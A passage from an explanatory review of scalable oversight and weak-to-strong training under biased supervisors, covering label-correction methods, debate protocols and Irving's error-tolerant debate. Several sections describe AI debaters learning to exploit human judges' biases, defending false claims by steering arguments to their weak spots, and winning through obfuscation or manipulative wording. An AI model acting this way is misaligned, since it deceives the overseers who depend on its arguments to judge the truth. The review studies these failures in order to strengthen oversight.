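Fine-tuning the models on synthetic examples of pupils who changed their minds only when the feedback was relevant raised their SFS. Qwen3-4B gained 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.250 on Eedi's questions, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.447 and 0.090. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on SFS usually raised the score further, and some of the improvement carried over from one set of problems to the other.

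A high SFS isn't evidence that a simulator behaves like a real pupil, because the study decided in advance how a faithful pupil should respond and didn't give the same feedback to real pupils. Some pupils would find their own mistake after hearing only that the answer was wrong, and others would keep it after a good explanation. The results do show that a prompted simulator could make a critic look very effective just because the simulator drops its errors so readily.

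### People checking an AI that is usually right

Adults checking an AI's answers can have the opposite problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. They began with data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that questioning the model closely contributed to this success.

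Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggests a simpler explanation for MMLU, the set of factual exam questions. In 399 attempts, people sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people who sent none were the most accurate. The pattern recurred in a replication with a stronger model.

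People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but only while the person knows things the model doesn't. The evidence is correlational, and people may have talked longer about harder questions. On the study's other task, reading comprehension, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy.

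*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, describes the first new experiment in full. In it, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5. They would have done better by always copying GPT-3.5's answer, since it was right 75% of the time on its own.

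They had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. Talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, based on the average change in log odds. But in 20 of the 72 cases where someone got the right answer despite the model's wrong initial guess, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation.

Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much accuracy improved. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, and in an exploratory analysis, people who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong.

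In the main experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| Result | With research guidance | Without guidance | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
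| Final accuracy | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Mean log odds given to the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Rise in those log odds from start to finish | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

GPT-4 was right on 75% of these questions, so both groups again did about as well as they would have by copying its answers. Among the 67 people in the first wave, guidance lowered accuracy slightly but significantly, from 74% to 72%. Guidance had no such effect in the second wave. Subject experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

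Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Research should on average lower confidence in a wrong answer if people weigh the evidence correctly, so this suggests that participants misread what they found. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support for it. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and misleading online material about some of them may have contributed to the increase in confidence.

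A simulator of these evaluators would have to adopt an AI's answer on unfamiliar subjects and follow wrong answers less strongly than right ones, but still too strongly. It would also have to count a failed search for contradictions as confirmation and gain little from the AI's advice on how to check its work. In the main experiment, the odds people gave to the correct answer varied much more between questions (a standard deviation of 0.85 in log odds) than between people (0.29). For tasks like this one, modeling the difficult questions accurately may therefore matter more than simulating many different kinds of people.

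### Modelling a judge with signal detection theory

An overall error rate combines two problems in a judge. The judge may be unable to tell true claims from false ones, or may be too ready to accept claims of either kind. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

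H is the share of true claims a judge accepts, and FA is the share of false claims the judge accepts. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a judge who can't tell true claims from false ones and rises as the judge gets better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, is negative for a judge who leans toward accepting claims.

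Applying these formulas to the agreement rates in the COVID-19 experiment shows that a single AI adviser barely changed people's sensitivity (from about 0.6 to 0.7), while their criterion fell from about 0 to −0.7.

A proposal on an AI alignment forum would use these measures to study human judges in debates. An ordinary language model would debate one fine-tuned on Psych-101, the record of human choices used to build Centaur, in the hope that the fine-tuned model would learn to exploit human biases. Judges would rate the truth of each smaller claim in the debate and their confidence in that rating, then choose a winner. Researchers could then calculate each judge's d′ and a related statistic, meta-d′, which measures how well the judge's confidence separates correct judgments from mistakes.

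A third model, also trained on Psych-101, would score each claim for its risk of exploiting a bias. The system would either hide high-risk claims or warn the judge about them. The proposal reports no experiment, and there appears to be no published test of the full design. Its author acknowledges that a model trained on choices in psychology experiments may not learn to recognize or produce manipulation in free-form arguments.

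Researchers have tested the measures on AI judges. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options moved language models' criterion by 0.78 on average and their sensitivity by only 0.16. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of how an AI had supposedly verified them. As these accounts grew more detailed, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models still caught nearly every bad recommendation, but the share of good ones they rejected rose from 39% to 60%.

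On average, detailed accounts made these models more suspicious, though two of the five barely changed. In contrast, Wen and colleagues' human evaluators approved more wrong answers after training made a model's work more convincing. Chen and colleagues tested no people, and the two studies' tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, partly because Chen and colleagues always showed the evidence against a bad recommendation. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that AI and human judges will be biased in the same direction.

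Sensitivity also differs from the reward a model gets for being right. When Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6's puzzle answers, reading a defence of each answer roughly doubled its d′, from 0.6 to 1.2, but its verdicts gave almost no extra incentive to be right. Two judges with the same d′ and c can also be fooled by entirely different claims. Matching both numbers is a better test than matching the error rate alone, but it doesn't establish that a simulator makes the mistakes humans make.

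### Biases chosen by the experimenter

Choosing a supervisor's errors by hand makes an experiment easier to interpret, but the result depends on the experimenter's guess about which errors people make. Choosing by hand also favours errors that a short rule can describe, and these may be unusually easy for a student model to learn. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) criticizes some earlier student simulators for the related assumption that learners differ in how often they make errors but not in what kinds they make. It builds its simulated learners from patterns in real students' answers instead.

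Yuan and colleagues propose a label that would at least make the guess explicit. At E0, designers specify nothing about a simulated learner's knowledge. E1 uses fixed error templates, E2 makes errors depend on progress through a curriculum, E3 gives the learner stable misconceptions, and E4 calibrates behaviour on human data. MalAlgoLib's simulated misconceptions would fit E3, while KASER, trained on real students' programs, comes closer to E4. The label describes a simulator's design, not its accuracy, so an E3 simulator could consistently apply a misconception that almost nobody has.

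Experimenters can reply that they don't need to identify the right bias if they test a wide enough range. Suppose one training method has PGRs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 under supervisors with three different biases, and another has 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2. Both average 0.5, but the first method's results depend little on which bias is most realistic. The second method is risky unless researchers know how closely people resemble the third supervisor. The biases tested should differ in ways that affect what a student learns, such as how predictable the errors are and whether the right answer remains the most common label.

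This is a good argument for comparing training methods on labels that are fixed in advance. It is less convincing when the student can influence the judge, because the student may find a weakness that the range doesn't include. Without evidence of how common each bias is, a range of invented biases also cannot predict the PGR that human supervisors would produce.

For multiple-choice questions, experimenters could avoid much of the guesswork by drawing the weak labels from real people's answers. If 45% of pupils chose the right option and 40% chose one wrong option, the labels would be drawn in those proportions. This would reproduce the group's error rate, which questions it found difficult, and its common wrong answers. Keeping each person's answers together would also preserve misconceptions that affect several questions. Experimenters can't learn from these records how people would respond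 to a new argument, so testing a persuadable supervisor would still require new experiments with people.

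## Training methods meant to resist systematic errors

Labels alone don't show which of them are wrong, so a training method that resists systematic errors needs another source of information. The methods below differ mainly in which source they use.

| Method | What it uses to tell an error from the truth | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | The student's own predictions | Mostly small models' errors, plus some artificial ones |
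| Iterative label refinement | The supervisor's choices between pairs of answers | Small models' errors and those of people short of time |
| Selective training | The student's estimate of what it knows, learned from correct labels on other datasets | Small models' errors |
| Trust functions | The supervisor's internal activations, plus correct labels on similar tasks | Small models' errors |
| Separate prediction of label and truth | Left open | No experiment |
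| Label-free elicitation | How well the model can predict each answer from the others | No weak labels, but some misleading prompts |

None of these studies trained a student on labels from a supervisor with a known misconception, so their results may not hold for such a supervisor.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues wanted students to learn what the supervisor was trying to teach without copying its mistakes. They added a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's own predictions:

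L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

For a yes-or-no question x, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes", f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from their target. The weight on the student's own prediction, α, starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

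The rounding cutoff moves so that exactly half of each batch becomes 1. This relies on knowing that "yes" and "no" are about equally common, which a developer may not know for a real task.

The two terms are equivalent to training the student toward a single target, (1 − α)f_w(x) + αf̂(x). Suppose the question is whether "accommodate" is spelled correctly, so the right answer is "yes". With α at 0.75 and a cutoff of 0.5, the targets are:

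| Student's probability of "yes" | Supervisor's probability of "yes" | Target |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.775 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

In the top row, the student is right and keeps its answer despite the supervisor's label. In the middle row, the student makes the same mistake as the supervisor, and training makes it more certain of the wrong answer. In the bottom row, the supervisor is right, but the student's own mistake outweighs the correct label.

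A student can end up in the middle row because it picked up a common misconception in pretraining or learned an error during fine-tuning. While α is small, the student trains almost entirely on the weak labels, so it may learn an error that is easy to learn before the confidence loss has much weight. The confidence loss then reinforces the student's own predictions, including that error.

On the 22 language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. The gain came mostly from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's.

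Later results are more mixed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B. The confidence loss raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61 on SciQ but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. GPT-2 got only 65% of the BoolQ questions right, so Qwen-14B may have learned too little from GPT-2's labels for reinforcing its own predictions to help. When the supervisor was Qwen-1.8B, which got 79% right, the loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 0.18 to 0.33.

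*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight gain using GPT-2 models on preference data about harmlessness. It set α to only 0.2 because small batches made the extra term unstable. At that weight, the target in the top row of the table would be 0.28, which favors the supervisor's label. The study got better results with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the prediction and the label in the loss.

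In the hardest test of the confidence loss so far, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's label into the prompt, and the loss recovered almost none of the performance gap on average.

### Having the supervisor compare answers

People who can't write a good answer can sometimes recognize one. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used this ability to repair a set of demonstrations, which are written answers that a student learns to imitate. Each round of iterative label refinement has four steps:

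1. Split the demonstrations in half and fine-tune a copy of the student on each half.
2. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it didn't train on.
3. Show the supervisor the old and new answers to each prompt, and keep whichever it prefers. At most 15% of the answers change in one round, starting with those where the supervisor is most confident.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on the repaired set.

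The split is there because a model tends to repeat a wrong answer it has trained on and is more likely to give a new answer to a prompt it hasn't seen.

In most of the experiments, a small language model wrote the demonstrations and another version of it made the comparisons. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Students trained on the demonstrations outperformed the small model, and refinement improved them further in all four combinations of task and model size.

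The team compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the small model supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons, DPO added little or nothing and sometimes made the student worse. It worked when the comparisons were always correct, even if the demonstrations weren't.

Ye and colleagues attribute the breakdown to DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the student over-optimized for the supervisor's mistaken preferences. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the student too close to the starting model, which had already learned the errors in the demonstrations. Label refinement avoids this dilemma by retraining from the original pretrained model each time.

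They then replaced the small model with people. Paid workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations, taking one to two minutes on each, and spent 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. Asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, one worker wrote about a forest missing from maps. A worker later chose the student's correct explanation instead. Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter student, refinement steadily improved the results. DPO either improved them slowly or rose quickly and then levelled off, depending on the penalty.

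The human results looked most like the simulations with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons. The workers could apparently still pick the better answer under time pressure, so the study provides less evidence about supervisors whose comparisons are also wrong. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that lack of time may not produce the same errors as lack of ability. They expect errors in this kind of task to be systematic, but they didn't deliberately introduce a particular error or measure which mistakes the student copied.

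Splitting the data doesn't help when the teacher gets every fraction problem wrong by applying the same mistaken rule. Both halves contain answers that follow her rule, so both copies of the student can learn it. If one copy does produce a correct answer, she will reject it in favour of the answer that fits her rule.

Ye and colleagues point out that the data improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer in more than half of all comparisons. If fractions make up a fifth of the comparisons, and the teacher always chooses wrongly on those but correctly on 90% of the others, she is right 72% of the time. The data as a whole can therefore improve while every fraction answer stays wrong.

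The supervisor's comparisons were still essential in these experiments. Performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced old answers with the student's new ones without asking the supervisor to compare the two.

### Choosing which labels to use

A simpler option is to discard the labels that seem least reliable. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. Like retraining on the student's most confident items, this filtering would do little about a supervisor's confident misconception.

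#### Using the student's answer where it knows better

Lang and colleagues tried to identify the questions on which the student doesn't need the supervisor. They took other datasets with correct labels, checked which questions the student got right, and trained the student to predict from a question whether it would answer correctly. The predicted probability is called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

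The P(IK) scores for SciQ look sensible. The student gave 99.6% to an item about which disease occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated (cancer), and 13.2% to one that proposed "continental shift" as the name for the movement of the Earth's plates.

When P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer and ignores the supervisor's. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label after a small adjustment:

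adjusted label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of similar questions

The average gives more weight to questions that the student represents as more alike. The table shows the PGR of this method with Qwen-14B as the student. CosmosQA tests commonsense reading.

| Supervisor | Task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
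| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective training did better in all six cases, though it also had correct labels from another dataset. Removing P(IK) lowered PGR on CosmosQA with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor from 0.45 to 0.21, no better than plain fine-tuning. Removing the adjustment lowered it only to 0.38.

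The adjustment would be a weak defence against systematic errors. If the supervisor's label is 0 and every similar question has the label 1, the adjusted label is only 0.1. And when a misconception affects a whole group of similar questions, the labels of those similar questions are wrong too.

P(IK) is more promising. If the student knows how to add fractions and recognizes that it does, it isn't trained on the supervisor's fraction labels, however systematic their errors are. The method could fail when the student shares the supervisor's mistake. Correct labels from the other datasets can train P(IK) to be low on such questions, but only if those datasets contain similar cases. Lang and colleagues found that P(IK) carried over from science questions to reading, commonsense and mathematics, but they didn't test it on a misconception shared by the student and supervisor.

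#### Learning when to trust the supervisor

*Trust Functions* trains a small classifier that uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The classifier learns from a dataset with correct labels, such as MMLU, and then scores the supervisor's answers on other datasets. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

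Of the labels that passed the filter, 98% were correct on multiple-choice questions with a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, compared with 69% on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems.

The filter made a large difference in one test where a one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model supervised a 13-billion-parameter one:

| Training of the 13-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---:|---:|
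| None | 73.8% | 0.81 |
| Weak labels for a random set of questions | 74.7% | 0.83 |
| Weak labels that passed the trust filter | 80.9% | 0.99 |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 1 |

The PGR figures understate the filter's effect because they are calculated from the supervisor's accuracy of 43.1%, and the student was far more accurate than that before any training. *Trust Functions* instead reports how much of the improvement from correct labels each method achieved, which was 12% for random weak labels and 96% for filtered ones.

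Human supervisors have no activations to read, so a developer would have to estimate trust from something else, such as a person's record on similar questions. The trust scores also became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

If a supervisor has a misconception about fractions, whether the classifier can detect the resulting errors depends largely on its training data. If that data includes fraction problems, the classifier can learn that the supervisor gets them wrong, even though the supervisor is confident in its answers. Otherwise, the supervisor's wrong answers may look just like its right ones. If the filter does remove every fraction label, the student has to work out fractions from other problems or from pretraining, much as in easy-to-hard generalization.

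### Predicting the label and the truth separately

The methods above give the student one answer to learn for each question. In an online discussion of the 2023 experiments, one participant suggested that the student instead predict both the label the supervisor will give and the right answer. For example, a student might predict that flattery will raise a rater's score without improving the answer. It could then account for the flattered rater's label without treating flattery as part of a good answer.

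If this worked, being good at predicting the supervisor would become an advantage instead of a weakness.

*Let's agree to disagree* (2019) describes an earlier model for medical images that predicted both each rater's label and the raters' consensus. The model could help identify raters who were unreliable or needed more training. But if all the raters make the same mistake, the consensus is wrong too.

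It is easy to train the prediction of the supervisor's label, because the labels are there to check it against. The prediction of the truth has nothing to check it. Two explanations fit the teacher's fraction labels equally well:

- The right answers follow ordinary arithmetic, and the teacher wrongly adds the denominators.
- Adding the denominators is correct, and the teacher makes no mistakes.

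The second explanation is simpler. More unlabelled data can't decide between the two, as in the coin-toss example from Li and Cai. Comparing several supervisors doesn't settle it either, because they share the error and a comparison reveals only where their errors differ.

Correct labels are the most direct way to settle the matter, but only if they cover the cases where the supervisor goes wrong. If 1% of the problems involve fractions, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none. If a student makes both predictions, experts could check the questions on which the two differ instead of a random sample.

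The participant suggested that the student run experiments. It would form competing theories about the supervisor's mistakes, then write questions that distinguish between them and are simple enough for the supervisor to answer well. For example, it could ask the teacher what half a cake and half a cake make. Her rule gives two quarters, but she will probably say a whole cake. This exposes the contradiction, though someone still has to decide to trust her answer about cake over her rule.

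Prior knowledge might also favour the right explanation. A Bayesian analysis on the Alignment Forum compares weak-to-strong generalization to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so must treat them as noise. The comparison works less well for misconceptions, since a false rule about fractions can be stated grammatically. The student would need another reason to find the rule implausible, such as a conflict with arithmetic they already know.

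Another participant warned that a student's accuracy might fall before it improves. As the student gets better at learning how the supervisor behaves, it may lose the helpful biases that had corrected the supervisor's mistakes. Its accuracy would recover only once it also learned when the supervisor would want to be overruled.

The proposal included no experiment. Harris and colleagues ran a simple, related test with suggestible evaluators, but the prompt described the evaluator's weakness, so the model didn't have to discover it.

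### Doing without the supervisor's labels

Label-free elicitation, also called unsupervised elicitation, trains a pretrained model on labels it generates itself. The model can't copy a supervisor's errors because it never trains on the supervisor's labels.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels that fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives each complete set of labels a score:

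U = α · P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked correct. α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the model could get a high score by giving every item the same label.

The method can't try every possible set of labels, so it searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

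Llama 3 models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels at checking grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On a set of preferences between chatbot answers, they did better than models trained on ordinary human labels. When the task was to guess an author's gender from a blog post, this method and training on correct labels both reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people.

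The team also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet in this way and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding.

The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to systematic errors, since it shows that without labels, a model can sometimes separate the truth from common misconceptions. But the test had been public for years, so the models may have seen discussion of its questions in pretraining.

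The method can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Without telling the model about this preference, they asked it which of two poems was better, and it did no better than chance.

In that test, the model had no information about what the person wanted. A case where the truth and a human belief are both salient is more worrying for oversight. The labels a misinformed pupil would give are also easy to predict from one another, and they need not contradict one another. A pupil who marks 1/2 + 1/4 = 2/6 as correct and 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 as incorrect has accepted only one answer to the sum, so I stays at 0.

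Most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a salient opinion, in the form of a character who agreed with one of the solutions.

For example, one of these methods, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to a statement and its opposite. The probe can do this by tracking truth, since exactly one of the two is true, but it can also do it by tracking the character's opinion, since the character agrees with one and disagrees with the other.

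The same thing happened with online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's predictions tracked the comment's toxicity about as closely as its explicitness, or more closely.

The methods were also poor at recognizing questions without a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments. A good method would give the political judgments scores near the middle. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well (AUC above 0.8), but all of them were nearly as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. Selective training depends on recognizing such questions, but it learns to do so from correct labels, which most of these methods didn't have.

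Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined up to 256 probes in the hope that some would track the truth, and the second added correct labels from easy problems. Both sometimes helped. For example, only certain combinations of probes followed factual accuracy at least as closely as political leaning. But no method was reliable on any of the three kinds of difficulty they studied, one of which was unbalanced training data.

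Canavan and colleagues trained no models on weak labels, so their study doesn't test the confidence loss or the other weak-to-strong methods. They also used a prompting method that takes less compute in place of Internal Coherence Maximization, because earlier work had found the two about equally accurate. They could see the failures only because they had correct answers to the hard questions. A developer who uses label-free elicitation because nobody can supply those answers might not notice that the model had learned to report someone's opinion.

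## What biased supervisors imply for debate and other oversight methods

The training methods above accept the supervisor's labels and try to limit the effect of errors in them. Oversight methods try to get better labels, for instance by asking several people, or by having AI systems break a hard question into easier ones and argue about them. Like the training methods, they handle random errors much better than errors that everyone shares.

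### More raters and shared errors

Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on two-choice questions, and a majority vote decides. If the raters' errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If 25 raters are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 98% of the time. But if the raters always give the same answer, as copies of one model might, the vote is right 70% of the time however many there are.

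Groups of people usually fall in between. Suppose a fifth of the questions involve fractions, and a common misconception makes each rater wrong on 70% of those. Each rater is right on 80% of the other questions, and all errors are independent. A single rater is again right 70% of the time overall.

| Raters | Independent errors | Identical raters | Common misconception, all questions | Common misconception, fractions only |
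|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 76% | 22% |
| 7 | 87% | 70% | 80% | 13% |
| 25 | 98% | 70% | 80% | 2% |

The vote corrects nearly all the other answers but makes the fraction answers worse, because it picks the most common answer, just as a well-fitted student does. Asking one person the same question repeatedly also removes slips but leaves the misconception.

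Better ways of combining scores don't solve this problem. *RoPoLL*, a method for pooling the scores of several AI judges, tolerates deliberate corruption of up to half of them, whereas a single corrupted judge can shift a plain average by any amount. But the method needs enough sound judges, and there are too few when most of the panel shares a misconception.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested votes among AI judges after giving some of them false beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, and three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted on who was right. A system prompt gave each judge either a true belief about the topic or a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two panels judged each debate, one in which most judges had the true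 belief and one in which most had the false belief.

After the debates, panels of three judges voted correctly 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, not a significant difference. Panels that simply voted as their prompts suggested would have scored 50%, so the majority's belief seems to have decided most cases.

Discussion among the judges helped only when the judges were different models. In seven-judge panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing the models.

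Human judges did better. Their majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after. Individually, they were right about 61% of the time after the debates, so voting added little.

### Debate with a limited number of wrong answers

In the version of debate that theorists study, one AI, called Alice, defends an answer that is too complicated for a person to judge. She breaks it into smaller claims. A second AI, Bob, picks a claim to challenge, and Alice breaks that one down further. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to check, so the person answers one small question instead of the thousands that make up the full argument.

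Most such proposals assume that the person gets the small questions right. If the person has a misconception about some of them, Alice can defend a false answer by steering the argument to those questions.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to relax that assumption. Irving works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and helped introduce debate in 2018. The proposal assumes that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It then adds three rules:

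- Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions for rejection.
- The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of questions.
- If the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that succeeds under every set of changes Bob is allowed to make. One of those sets consists of exactly the questions the person gets wrong, so a winning argument would also succeed if Bob corrected every human error.

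Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. Alice's claim holds if most of 25 pieces of evidence support it, and the person judges each piece separately. Alice needs 13 pieces to remain accepted after Bob's changes, so she wins only if the person accepts at least 23 before them. If her claim instead depends on a chain of five necessary steps, Bob can defeat her by changing one answer, even when every step is correct.

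The protocol therefore becomes safer by rejecting some true claims. It gets its redundancy from asking different questions, rather than from taking a vote on one question. Asking 25 people the same question wouldn't help Alice, because Bob could mark that question once and replace all their answers.

Nobody could write out Bob's classifier question by question, so Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff can say whether he would reject a given question, and he returns to the saved state after each answer, which keeps his decisions consistent. Developers can ask him a sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out much of the debate in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to build him up gradually.

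Real debaters also have limited computing power, and Irving is unsure how much of the result would hold for them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can win under the original form of debate by splitting an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw, even knowing there is one. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda notes that debaters in earlier OpenAI studies with people could win this way, or by using ambiguous language.

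### Which questions the 1% refers to

The main difficulty with Irving's proposal is deciding which questions to count when measuring ε. Suppose a teacher gets every problem about adding fractions wrong and every other question right, and these problems make up 1% of the questions in ordinary lessons. Training rewards Alice for winning, so she learns to defend false claims with arguments that depend on adding fractions. If these problems come to make up 40% of the questions in debates, the teacher's error rate in debates is 40%, although she is no worse at arithmetic than before.

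In general, if trained debaters are k times as likely as usual to ask a question she gets wrong, her error rate goes from ε to kε. Here, k is 40.

The limit on Bob's changes could apply to the questions in debates or to those in ordinary lessons, and both choices cause trouble. If Bob may change 1% of the answers given in debates, he can correct only one in forty of the teacher's errors, and many false claims will win. If he may mark 1% of ordinary lesson questions, he can mark every problem about adding fractions, which restores the protection, but he can also mark every question on any other rare topic. For example, if questions about tides make up less than 1% of ordinary lessons, Bob could replace every answer in a debate about tides and win regardless of the truth.

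Irving points out that developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know the ordinary distribution. They would still have to assume, or somehow show, that people answer the debaters' questions well.

Training would probably shift the questions toward people's weak spots. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Wording can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), techniques such as jargon and fallacies moved 369 people's verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. In Irving's setup, a reworded question can count as a different question, so debaters could stay on the same subject and still find questions that people get wrong.

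### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment. For many important questions, no true answers are available to compare with the human ones.

Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time answer some questions more accurately, so comparing their answers with ordinary ones would give some idea of ε. This also requires knowing how often each question comes up, which Irving concedes is hard. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this isn't ideal but expects to need it for several safety settings.

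The first reply works only when experts don't share the error. If experts and ordinary raters give the same wrong answer, the comparison won't detect the error, and the estimate of ε will be too low. The second reply gives the largest error rate the system can tolerate, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. If the system can tolerate 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the procedure would not reveal that the limit had been exceeded.

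Dai also doubted that many useful arguments could survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If Alice and Bob debate one program, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers are relevant. Bob could mark every relevant question, and Alice would struggle to win unless she could prove her answer without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how well the analogy applied to human judges, and asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question under debate.

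Irving's reply didn't address this objection, but in his written protocol the question does come first. Making Bob choose earlier would stop him from targeting a particular debate, but he would then need to know in advance where people go wrong on every topic.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a much more complex theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under someone's influence. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, while others produce predictable ones. This is a serious problem for estimating ε, since a rate measured with rested, unhurried people may not hold for debate judges.

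### Rejecting fragile arguments

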